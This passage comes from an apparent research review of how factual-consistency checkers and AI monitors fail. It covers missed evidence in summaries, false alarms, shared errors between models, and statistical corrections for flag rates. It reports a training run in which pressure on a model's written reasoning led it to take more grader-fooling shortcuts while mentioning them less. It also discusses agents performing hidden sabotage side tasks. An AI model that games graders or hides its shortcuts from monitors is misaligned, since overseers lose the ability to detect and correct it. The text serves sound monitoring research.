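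Larger reward models, and reward models trained on more data, allowed more optimization before quality fell. In these experiments, the drift penalty had about the same effect as stopping the training early, and gave no better quality for a given amount of drift. It can keep a model from going past the peak in quality, but someone still has to find that peak, and they can't find it from the score being optimized.

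### Are the gains only copying?

A summarizer trained for consistency can easily improve by copying more from the source. Copied sentences are usually faithful, so even human raters will find fewer errors. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2022) asked how much of the reported progress came from copying. They divided the training examples into four groups by how much the reference summary copied from its source, and trained a summarizer on each group. Human ratings of their summaries showed how much faithfulness to expect at each level of copying.

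Existing methods for improving faithfulness did not consistently beat ordinary summarizers that copied as much from the source text. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a new method raises the share of faithful summaries from 75% to 83%, but also makes the summarizer copy 80% of its words instead of 70%. If an ordinary summarizer that copies 80% of its words is faithful 85% of the time, more copying alone could account for the new method's improvement.

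Such a gain can still be useful, since a reader who wants a reliable summary may not mind copied sentences. But a developer would be wrong to conclude that the system has learned to rephrase accurately. Copying also doesn't prevent every error. For example, "Work will begin in May" is copied word for word from the bridge story, so training that rewards copying does not discourage that error.

Ladhak and colleagues also showed that the trade-off can be improved. They trained a selector on human labels to pick, from the four summarizers' outputs, a summary that was likely to be faithful and copied as little as possible. Its choices were both more faithful and less copied than the ordinary summarizer's.

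The strongest evidence that training on a checker can work comes from Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. They rewarded a summarizer based on a large entailment model's estimate of the probability that the summary follows from the source. Human raters found the resulting summaries more faithful, more concise and better at including important information.

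The researchers knew that a summarizer could score well with an entailment model by copying the source or by writing summaries too short to contain errors. To limit this, they used a drift penalty like Stiennon and colleagues' and treated its strength as a tradeoff between consistency and informativeness. The importance ratings suggest that the summaries didn't avoid errors by leaving out important content, but they don't rule out some extra copying.

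This success doesn't really conflict with the failure of harder training on Reddit summaries, because Stiennon and colleagues also got large gains before they trained harder. In both successes, the summarizer started out competent and stayed fairly close to its starting point, and people judged the results. The entailment model was also much stronger than those that had failed at reranking in 2019. It isn't clear how much each of these factors helped, since neither paper varied all of them separately.

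### Newer training methods

Some later systems reward several qualities at once. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write long answers whose claims a checker compares with web search results. Rewarding only the share of supported claims would favour short or evasive answers, so they also rewarded detail and relevance. On six benchmarks, the share of unsupported claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points and answers became 23% more detailed. However, these measurements were automatic and used the same kind of checker as the training did, so, as in the *X-FACTOR* table, some of the gain may be a higher score from the checker without any improvement in accuracy.

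Another approach is to train a model without a checker's score. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) take correct summaries, insert errors, and train a model to prefer the correct version. The errors include false names and numbers and invented material. The researchers know which version they altered, so they don't need a checker to tell them which one to reward.

Lakara and colleagues warn that a model trained to prefer correct summaries over altered ones may still learn to prefer the style of the correct summaries instead of their accuracy if the two versions differ too much in style. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, an automatic faithfulness score rose from 0.72 to 0.77 when the altered summaries contained false details and a little invented material. With a lot of invented material, the score was 0.71, lower than the 0.73 from ordinary training on good summaries. The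 benefit was smaller for a 7-billion-parameter model, whose score rose from 0.95 to 0.96 with either kind of training.

FaithLens, whose training rewarded useful explanations, is a rare recent case with some evidence from human raters. But they rated how informative its explanations were, and an informative explanation may not give the real reasons for a verdict.

### Training that acts on a model's written reasoning

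Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning partly to see whether a model has taken a shortcut, such as exploiting a fault in the program that grades its work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a training run in which the model's written reasoning could directly affect its reward.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

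The 61% is easy to misread as a fall in the number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed. If shortcuts rose by 26% along with the features that suggest them, the other figures imply a much smaller fall:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

By this rough calculation, shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by about 10% and those it didn't mention quadrupled. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but apparently in fewer or less obvious words. A program that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement even though the behaviour got worse.

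This was one small run and not part of any production model, but Google could compare it with a similar run. In that run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant after the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change in wording. That pressure doesn't explain the increase in shortcuts, which probably came from the rest of the training, since a shortcut that fools the grader earns a reward.

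The summarizers and this model both changed in ways that raised a score without producing what the score was meant to encourage, but the consequences differ. A summary is the end product, and anyone with the source can check whether it has got worse. A summarizer that copies more is usually more faithful, so the easy way to a higher score brings some benefit. A monitor uses written reasoning as evidence of what the model is doing. The pressure made that evidence less complete without removing the shortcuts, which is worse than leaving the reasoning alone.

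Keeping the reasoning out of the training signal helps to preserve it as a measurement, but doesn't address the 11.2% of shortcuts that went unmentioned at the start. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a way to make reasoning more useful to monitors without training against one. The method rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the model's output, meaning how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. It was tested on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, one of them through training against a monitor, and it helped in all three cases. It may not expose every shortcut, because reasoning can predict exactly what a program will contain without revealing that the program cheats.

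## Do AI monitors show the same failures?

AI monitors show many of the same failures as factual consistency checkers. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models now commonly review an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. Such monitors, and the LLM judges that grade agents, can miss evidence in long records, flag correct work and accept text that only looks like work. The comparison with factual consistency checkers is most direct for monitors that rely on summaries.

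### Monitoring through summaries

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of its Claude model that could operate a computer. Monitoring it was difficult partly because a harmful pattern can consist of harmless-looking interactions. Clicking a button on a website could be a software test or part of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A program that judges one interaction at a time may not be able to tell the difference. In February 2025, Sumers and colleagues described a monitor that summarizes at two levels:

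1. A language model compresses each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a few hundred tokens. This summary covers what the user wanted and what happened in the real world.
2. A language model then reads a batch of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a usage summary. It describes the types of use, analyses possible harms and cites typical interactions.

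The model also assigns a level of harm, which helps determine what people should review. Its instructions describe known harms, but it is meant to flag others too. For instance, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the instructions did not explicitly cover.

Each level of summary can lose information. Suppose an agent installs Friday's update without running the required tests. The first summary might read "The agent installed an update on Friday", and the second might mention only "routine software maintenance". Both are true, so a factual consistency checker, which doesn't check for omissions, would rightly pass them. But nobody who read them would suspect a problem. A monitor's summaries therefore have to be complete as well as accurate.

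Anthropic's staff compared interaction summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original records, which came from real use and from colleagues' deliberate attempts at misuse. They rated each summary's accuracy and completeness on a four-point scale from "yes" to "no". If "yes" and "mostly" count as good enough for judging harm, 96% of the summaries were accurate enough and 98% were complete enough.

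These are good results, but a usage summary can draw on hundreds of interactions. If it covers 300 and the same rates apply, about six of the summaries it relies on will omit something important. The overall percentages also don't show whether harmful interactions were harder to summarize than ordinary ones.

Usage summaries were harder to check because they draw general conclusions that no single passage can confirm. Reviewers read the usage summary first. If they agreed that it suggested a violation, they read the original interactions it cited and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues found the usage summaries highly reliable in practice.

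This procedure is good at exposing false alarms, because reviewers check the evidence before they act on a suspicion. It is much worse at exposing missed violations, because if the usage summary leaves out the harm, reviewers have no reason to open the record and will miss the harm just as the model did.

The citations don't solve this problem, because the model is unlikely to cite an interaction whose importance it missed. The random sample helps if violations are common. But if only one of 300 interactions is a violation and a reviewer reads 20 at random, the chance of finding it is 1 in 15.

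### One summary for many checks

Summaries can also reduce the work of checking old records when an organization adopts a new rule and wants to know whether its agents have already broken it. Rereading every record for every new rule takes a lot of work. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) had one model turn each record into a "ledger", a factual account of what the agent did, without access to the rules that would be checked later. A second model then checked each rule using only the ledger.

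They used the same 12-billion-parameter model for writing and reading, and tested it on 900 records from three benchmarks. In half of the records from one benchmark, SHADE-Arena, the agent had completed a hidden side task. The other two, τ-bench and τ²-bench, involve customer service. The best ledgers were prose accounts of about 1,100 tokens. These are some of the AUCs, where 0.5 is chance:

| Task | Reading the ledger | Reading the full record |
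|---|---|---|
| Rules about single actions (SHADE-Arena) | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Rules that combine several facts (SHADE-Arena) | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Rules about single actions (τ-bench) | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| The same rules without tool names (τ-bench) | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Detecting sabotage in computer use | 0.77 | 0.90 |

The ledger was significantly better on four of the eight sets of rules, with no clear difference on the other four. On the SHADE-Arena rules that combine several facts, it beat a 31-billion-parameter model that read the full record. Most of that advantage came from one rule, which forbade emails to any address the user had not mentioned. A model checking this rule has to compare addresses from different parts of the record, and a short ledger puts them close together. A good summary can therefore help a monitor when the evidence is scattered.

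A ledger also saves money when the same record is checked more than once. Writing a ledger for a SHADE-Arena record took about 32,000 tokens, and each check then took about 2,100, compared with 30,100 for reading the full record. Eight separate checks would take about 49,000 tokens with a ledger and 241,000 without one.

The ledgers failed when they left out information a rule depended on. In the computer-use records, much of the evidence was in long files and command outputs. Ledgers also did worse on two rules that required judging a message's content or whether the user had asked for an action. In the τ²-bench records, where users can also act, ledgers often did not record who had taken an action, which caused false alarms about the agent.

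The ledger's format also mattered. Nagarajan and colleagues examined 611 actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file. Prose ledgers recorded this detail with the action in 71% of cases, but ledgers with fixed sections did so in only 30%. One ledger with fixed sections reduced ten purchases to a single line and lost an amount that a spending rule required. Every later check relies on the same ledger, so a fact left out of it is unavailable to all of them. The researchers therefore advise organizations to keep the full records.

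Some agents also summarize their own work. *HANSEL* (2026), a study of how people check web agents, lists these summaries alongside links to the pages an agent visited and the full record of its steps. It describes the full record as the richest of the three, although most tools for exploring such records are for developers. An agent's own summary is weaker evidence than a ledger written by a separate model, because the agent decides what to leave out.

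### Evidence scattered across a record

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. They generated test conversations, an LLM judge scored each one, and an automatic quality gate decided whether it passed. People then read the transcripts. In one batch, they found nine recurring problems, two of which the gate had caught. In a larger batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, none of which the gate had caught.

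Many of the problems involved several turns. In one conversation, a customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy, and then told the agent to confirm the order anyway. To judge the agent's response, a reader has to compare the allergy with the contents of the cart.

This resembles the trouble that checkers have with claims based on distant passages, but much of the failure had a simpler cause. The judge added notes about suspected bugs to 125 of 220 conversations. According to a keyword search, 114 of these notes described a problem with the cart or with confirming an order. The judge had only three scores for recording such problems: the customer's intent, the brand's voice and personalization. In 113 of the 114 cases, it marked down the brand's voice.

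The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke one of a few fixed rules. The judge's scores and notes could not change the result, however accurate they were.

Connecting the notes to the gate might not be enough, because nobody checked whether the notes were right. The judge wrote one for 57% of the conversations. When two people independently read a sample of 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. Unless the samples were very different, many of the notes were probably false alarms. The researchers also deliberately included many conversations with problems spread over several turns, so the gate might catch a larger share of defects in ordinary use.

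A more controlled test gives better evidence that long records cause problems for judges. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) took records and reports by research agents, introduced one error into each, and tested whether judges scored the original higher. The best of 14 judges did so for 45.7% of reasoning errors, 54.5% of errors in using tools and 47.5% of errors in reports. A tie, such as four points out of five for both versions, counted as a failure, so a result below 50% isn't necessarily worse than chance.

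When the models judged single steps instead of the whole record, GPT-5.4's success rate on reasoning errors rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 24.1% to 55.4%. Some failures, such as drifting away from the question, were easier to find in the whole record. But judges given the whole record missed many errors that they could recognize when shown the step alone.

### Higher detection, more false alarms

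A monitor can raise its detection rate simply by flagging more. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, started with 450 correct solutions to mathematical problems and replaced one step in each with a plausible step that did not follow. Three judges read the solution up to that step and decided whether the step was valid. The researchers then repeated the test with the original steps to measure false alarms. The last column is calculated from the other two:

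| Judge | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 82.6% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 85.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 has the highest detection rate and the lowest balanced accuracy. If 10 of 1,000 steps were invalid, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini would each catch about nine at these rates, but DeepSeek-V3.1 would also flag 293 valid steps, compared with 103 for o4-mini. DeepSeek-V3.1's small lead in detection might be due to chance.

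False alarms were more common when the judges read whole solutions and had to find the invalid step. They flagged 40% to 55% of the error-free solutions.

Judging each step separately might not reduce that number. Half of the solutions had at least 13 steps. If o4-mini had a 10.4% chance of flagging each valid step, independently of the others, it would flag at least one step in 76% of correct 13-step solutions. Wang and colleagues found that judging smaller parts exposes more errors, but they compared pairs of scores, so their test did not measure how many extra false alarms this would cause.

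The judges were also poor at detecting missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle part of each solution and asked the judges to rate completeness from 0 to 4. The judges' average ratings ranged from 2.9 to 3.3, while a reference rating from GPT-4.1, which was given the deleted steps, averaged 2.2. The exact gap is uncertain because GPT-4.1 was also one of the judges, but even GPT-4.1 rated the same incomplete solutions much higher when it was not given the deleted steps. A monitor might similarly accept a fluent record of an update even though the agent never ran the tests.

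### Text that looks like work

Some early checkers gave high scores to unsupported summaries that copied the source's wording. Judges of agents can make a related mistake when an agent writes text that looks like the result of an action.

*OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tested 42 models on 233 agent tasks. For tasks that a program could not fully score, an LLM judge received the instructions, a summary of the agent's steps, the files it had produced and a scoring guide. The researchers used fixed rules to select positive scores that seemed poorly supported. Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed the full records and rejected 143 scores, or 3.5% of the 4,096 judged runs.

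In one case, an agent had to identify the author of a book from a picture, find out what disease the author died of, and save the answer in a file. It wrote text that looked like a command to save the correct answer but never executed a command, so the file did not exist. The judge gave it full marks. There were 20 such cases. In another 86, the agent repeated itself until it ran out of room and left the task unfinished, but still received credit.

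In 26 cases, the judge also confused the scoring guide with the agent's work. One agent wrongly reported that a table contained no unusual values. The guide listed two such values, and the judge credited the agent with finding them.

The 3.5% figure is probably an underestimate, because Claude reviewed only the 182 scores the rules had selected. But 124 of the 143 errors involved 12 models running on a single graphics processor with limited room for text, and only 19 involved the 30 commercial models. These agents were not trying to fool the judge. Simple checks would catch some of the mistakes, since a program can confirm that a file exists without relying on a language model.

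### Do monitors make the same mistakes as agents?

A second model is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. They built on an existing measure called error consistency,

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

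where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of cases in which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors are independent.

Suppose two monitors are each right in 90% of cases. If their errors are independent, they will be both right or both wrong in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of cases. If they are actually both right or both wrong in 91% of cases, then $k$ is 0.5, and both are wrong in 5.5% of cases instead of 1%. The second monitor would then be right in fewer than half of the cases the first gets wrong. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by using the models' probabilities and by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

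They then had nine judges mark other models' answers to difficult questions without giving the judges an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5 7B's 41%.

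As with self-preference, shared misconceptions could explain this without any favouritism. If an agent wrongly treats a command as safe, a monitor based on a similar model may make the same mistake. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

Mittal and Arike are more hopeful about their three judges, whose misses they describe as complementary. They estimate that combining judges could detect over 98% of the invalid steps. But their counts suggest that the misses overlap a lot. Of the 36 invalid steps that o4-mini missed, 32 were also missed by at least one other judge. If the errors were independent, we would expect about eight.

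Even judges that share many errors can catch more invalid steps together than separately, but together they also raise more false alarms. If a step counts as suspicious whenever any of the three judges flags it, the combined false-alarm rate will be at least 29.6%, which is DeepSeek-V3.1's rate alone. If two judges had to agree, there would be fewer false alarms but more missed invalid steps.

### Where the comparison breaks down

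Ordinary summarizers do not try to evade checkers, so results from their summaries probably overstate how well a monitor would detect an agent that hid what it was doing. The SHADE-Arena records did contain hidden side tasks, but Nagarajan and colleagues did not test agents that tried to keep evidence out of the ledger. The summary results are a better guide to how well a monitor would detect accidental failures, such as forgetting to run the tests. These failures matter too. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organization, includes both mistakes and unauthorized actions among the things that monitoring should detect.

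It is usually harder to define acceptable conduct than to define when a source supports a summary, so test labels for monitors are likely to be less reliable than those for summary metrics. In the coffee study, two people independently read 80 conversations, and their agreement on whether a defect was present had a kappa of only 0.61. But some rules for agents are clearer than many questions about summaries. For example, a short program can determine whether an agent emailed an address that the user never mentioned.

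Precise questions seem to help monitors. Nagarajan and colleagues first asked their reader to score how suspicious a record was under each rule, with the highest scores for clear, covert violations. When they asked only whether the agent had broken the rule, the AUC for SHADE-Arena rules that combine several facts rose from 0.78 to 0.86 with ledgers and from 0.71 to 0.76 with full records.

Monitoring is also harder because the record can be incomplete, whereas a factual consistency checker always has the complete source. A monitor that blocks actions, for example, must decide before the rest of the record exists. But a monitor may be able to fill some of the gaps. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting their judge look up the current contents of the cart. A factual consistency checker can't gather more evidence this way, because it must judge the summary against the source alone.

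Serious violations are probably rare, so most flags may be false alarms. Nagarajan and colleagues' reader used prose ledgers to check the SHADE-Arena rules that combine several facts. It caught 60% of violations when false alarms were limited to 10% of records without violations. At those rates, if 10 of 10,000 records contained a violation, the reader would raise 6 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones.

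Rarity also makes it harder to measure what a monitor misses. UK AISI built a monitor to detect cheating by models during its evaluations, and used examples that people had found by hand to estimate how much the monitor missed. But people may overlook the same subtle cases as the monitor. UK AISI treats the monitor's counts as minimum estimates.

The last major difference favours monitors, which can use general models much stronger than the small checkers behind many of the earlier results. None of the studies of agents described here tested the leading models of late 2026 as monitors, so the error rates they report may be too high for those models. But agents are also improving, and UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening. If models' mistakes also continue to become more alike,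 stronger monitors will still miss some of the mistakes that equally strong agents make.

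## How should a monitor's verdicts be tested and read?

Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 records of an agent's work, and 1% of them contain a violation. The monitor has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, so its balanced accuracy is 80%, about the same as the best factual consistency checkers. It flags 80 of the 100 records with violations and 1,980 of the 9,900 without, so only 3.9% of its 2,060 flags are correct.

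### Why most flags are false when violations are rare

Perfect detection would raise the share of real flags only from 3.9% to 4.8%. Lowering the false-alarm rate makes a much bigger difference:

| False-alarm rate | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 1,980 | 3.9% |
| 10% | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| 1% | 80 | 99 | 44.7% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 10 | 89% |

A flag multiplies the odds of a violation by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Before the monitor reads a record, the odds are 1 to 99. With a 20% false-alarm rate, a flag raises them to 4 to 99, and with a 1% rate it raises them to 80 to 99. Even the weaker flag is evidence, but it starts from very low odds. (In practice, a stricter threshold that lowers the false-alarm rate will usually lose some of the 80 violations as well.)

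Benchmarks can hide this problem because violations are common in them. If half of the records were bad, 80% of the flags from the monitor with a 20% false-alarm rate would be real, and its F1 would be 0.80. On the 10,000 records above, its F1 is 0.07. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore leaves out F1 and reports how much misuse a monitor detects while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless records. That makes monitors comparable, but a 10% limit would still allow nearly 990 false flags among these records. A team should base its limit on how many flags it can review.

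Some monitors in use raise far fewer alarms. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI ran a monitor on its internal coding agents for five months, covering tens of millions of records. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. Even if all the alerts were false, there was at most about one false alarm per 10,000 records. The count doesn't show how much the monitor missed. The monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, but employees can only report what they notice.

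### Estimating the true rate from the flags

The share of records flagged is a poor estimate of the share that contain violations: 20.6% against 1% in the example. Rearranging the earlier formula for the flagged share, $r = pd + (1-p)f$, gives the true rate $p$ in terms of $r$, the detection rate $d$ and the false-alarm rate $f$:

$$p = \frac{r-f}{d-f}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, it gives (0.206 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 1%, which is the true rate.

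But an error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate shifts the corrected estimate by more than 1.6 points, which is more than the true rate. If the false-alarm rate is really 21%, the same flags give (0.206 − 0.21) / 0.59, or −0.7%, which is impossible. If it is 19%, they give 2.6%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to LLM judges and show how to calculate its uncertainty. If the monitor reads $n$ records, and people have labelled $m_0$ good records and $m_1$ violations to measure its error rates, the variance of the estimate is approximately

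$$\frac{1}{(d-f)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + p^2\,\frac{d(1-d)}{m_1}\right].$$

With 1,600 labelled good records and 100 labelled violations, the 95% margin in the example is about 3.5 percentage points either way, mostly because of the middle term, the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate. If people labelled 1,600 records at random and counted the violations, the margin would be about 0.5 points, so for this monitor the correction is much less precise than a direct count. If the monitor's false-alarm rate were 1%, the correction's margin would shrink to 0.7 points.

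The correction is more useful when the judge is accurate and the event is not too rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a study of scientific peer review, in which GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. The model had a detection rate of 87.1% and a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. At those rates, the correction leaves a raw figure of 20% unchanged but reduces a raw figure of 5% to 2.1%.

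### A monitor that flags nothing

The correction fails when a monitor raises no flags. In the batch of 100 coffee-shop conversations that Zhang and colleagues studied, the quality gate flagged nothing, although people confirmed 23 defects. With $r = 0$, the formula gives $-f/(d-f)$, which is zero or negative for any monitor better than chance, whatever the true number of defects. If a gate never flags anything, $d$ and $f$ are both zero and the formula becomes 0/0.

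A monitor may raise no flags because there are no defects or because it can't detect them. Its output is the same in both cases, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that human data are necessary. Those data could come from planted defects. If the gate had caught 80% of realistic planted defects, a lack of flags would have been good evidence that real defects were rare.

A monitor can also flag few conversations when many are defective. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a monitor with a detection rate of around 20% flags 10% of conversations, the true defect rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%. The calculation is only illustrative, because the researchers assumed the false-alarm rate and based the detection rate on recurring problems rather than single conversations.

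### When do the error rates carry over?

The correction treats the human labels as correct and assumes that the monitor's error rates are the same on the labelled records as on the others. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) adds that the two sets must be independent samples and that $d$ and $f$ must differ. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the proportion of bad items differs between the two sets, provided the error rates stay the same. A team can therefore measure the error rates on a set in which half the records contain violations, but only if those violations are as hard to detect as real ones.

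Error rates may also change with the model being judged. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two language models answer exam questions and two others judge the answers. On biology questions, one judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a balanced accuracy of 59% on Gemma 3 12B's answers and 76% on Qwen 2.5 7B's. On mathematics questions, it had 82% and 84%. In one biology comparison, applying the same error rates to both models gave a confident but wrong result about which model did better. In simulations, correcting with shared error rates could be worse than not correcting at all, especially when $d - f$ was small.

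Another approach combines the human labels and the monitor's verdicts in a single estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within ranges that the labelled data make plausible. On real datasets, this reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the other methods. A version that allowed different error rates at different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with few labels. The method assumes that all samples are independent and come from the same model.

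Their analysis also indicates how much verdicts can add to human labels. For a standard combined estimate with unlimited verdicts, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between labels and verdicts,

$$\rho^2 = \frac{(d-f)^2\,p(1-p)}{r(1-r)}.$$

This is 2% for the monitor with a 20% false-alarm rate, so thousands of its verdicts would add almost nothing to the labels. It is 35% with a 1% false-alarm rate. Shen and colleagues also show that when failures are rare, a mistake about the false-alarm rate matters more than one about the detection rate, and 99 times as much when the base rate is 1%.

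### Recalibrating the threshold

A team with some human labels can also move the monitor's threshold. Godbole and Jia tried this with Bespoke-MiniCheck on the four parts of RAGTruth. They used the human labels for one system's claims to make an adjustment, and then estimated the share of unsupported claims for each of the other five systems. These are the average errors in the estimates, in percentage points:

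| Text | No adjustment | Rogan-Gladen correction | Threshold that matches the human error rate | Threshold with the best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Answers to search queries | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Descriptions of businesses | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Setting the threshold so that the checker flagged as many claims as people did improved the estimates for all four kinds of text. Setting it to maximize balanced accuracy made them all worse, probably because balanced accuracy gives a few unsupported claims as much weight as many supported ones. The threshold that maximizes it can therefore flag far too many claims.

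The Rogan-Gladen correction helped with only one kind of text. It did worst when the researchers calibrated it on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the system with the fewest errors, because there were too few unsupported claims to measure the detection rate. With that calibration, the average error on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries reached 65.6 points. Godbole and Jia advise against calibrating this correction on the best system. A team that monitors a well-behaved agent has the same problem, because ordinary records will contain hardly any violations.

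Even the best adjustment was off by as much as 13.1 points on the business descriptions. It corrects only the total, by letting false alarms cancel out misses, and doesn't help the checker tell supported claims from unsupported ones. When the share of unsupported claims changes, the false alarms and misses may no longer cancel out. Suppose 10% of claims are unsupported, and the checker catches 70% of them but wrongly flags 3.3% of the supported ones. It will flag 10% of all claims, which is the right total. On a system with only 2% unsupported claims, the same checker would flag 4.7%, more than twice the true rate.

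### Letting the judge abstain

A judge can decline to give a verdict on some items. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had small language models judge whether answers to factual questions were correct. An uncertain judge received web search results and tried again, then abstained if it was still uncertain.

The researchers used labelled examples to decide how much uncertainty to accept. For each threshold, they counted the errors among the accepted verdicts and calculated an upper confidence limit on the error rate. They chose the thresholds that accepted the most verdicts while keeping this limit below a target. To support a 5% target with 95% confidence, for example, a judge needs at least 59 accepted verdicts without an error.

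Average error rates stayed at or below the target in every test, but judges gave few verdicts when the target was strict. With a 5% target, Qwen3 14B judged Qwen3 8B's answers to 21% of the questions in TriviaQA and 2% of those in HotpotQA, a harder set. With a 20% target, it judged all of the TriviaQA answers and 86% of the HotpotQA answers. Search often let the judge rule on many more questions. On another set, with a 20% target, it raised the share that Qwen3 8B could judge from 7% to 82%.

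The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. It applies to thresholds fixed in advance, so searching through many pairs of thresholds weakens it unless the calculation accounts for the search. In the main experiments, another language model labelled each answer by comparing it with a reference. Badshah and colleagues also left out the human review of abstentions, which would be a large part of the work in practice.

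A limit on the overall error rate is also unsuitable when violations are rare. If 1% of records contain a violation, a monitor that passes every record without abstaining is wrong on only 1% of them, so it meets a 5% limit without catching any violations. A team that lets its monitor abstain needs separate limits for missed violations and false alarms.

### Many checks on one record

Small error rates add up when a monitor checks every part of a record. If one flagged sentence is enough to flag a text, as with SummaC's minimum score, independent false alarms on 5% of sentences would flag 40% of correct ten-sentence texts. The same rate per step would flag 99.4% of correct 100-step records, and reducing that to 1% would require a rate per step of about 0.01%. In practice, false alarms often cluster in the same records, which lowers the share of correct records flagged, so it is better to measure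 false alarms on whole records. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) does this by defining the false-alarm risk as the chance of an alarm at any step of a safe sequence.

Scoring whole records can also reward a lucky mistake. If a monitor wrongly flags an innocent step early and misses the later violation, the record still counts as detected. Pramod and colleagues therefore give credit only if the first flag comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the moment it carries out the harmful goal. In one of their records, an agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A first flag at message 1 would earn no credit because the agent hadn't done anything wrong yet, and neither would one at message 71, after the passwords had been sent.

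One study tested 17 monitor configurations on attacks in which a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. The best kind of monitor distinguished harmful from harmless records with an AUC of 0.95, but all the monitors were poor at raising the first flag at the right time. A high AUC therefore doesn't show that a monitor could stop an attack.

### Adding a second monitor

If two monitors each miss 20% of violations and their misses are independent, both will miss only 4%. But if there are 10% that neither can detect, perhaps because they share a misconception, and their other misses are independent, both will miss 11%, even though each still misses 20% on its own. If they miss exactly the same cases, the second monitor adds nothing. Models share many errors, so a team should run both monitors on the same test records and count the violations that both miss.

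A second monitor also changes the number of false alarms. If each monitor catches 80% of violations and flags 20% of good records, as before, and their errors are independent, then flagging a record when either monitor flags it would catch 96% of the violations but also flag 36% of the good records. If 1% of records are violations, only 2.6% of those flags would be correct. Requiring both monitors to flag a record would catch 64% of the violations and flag 4% of the good records, and 13.9% of the flags would be correct. Requiring agreement would help less if the monitors shared false alarms, as accepting either flag does when they share misses.

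### A test procedure for monitors

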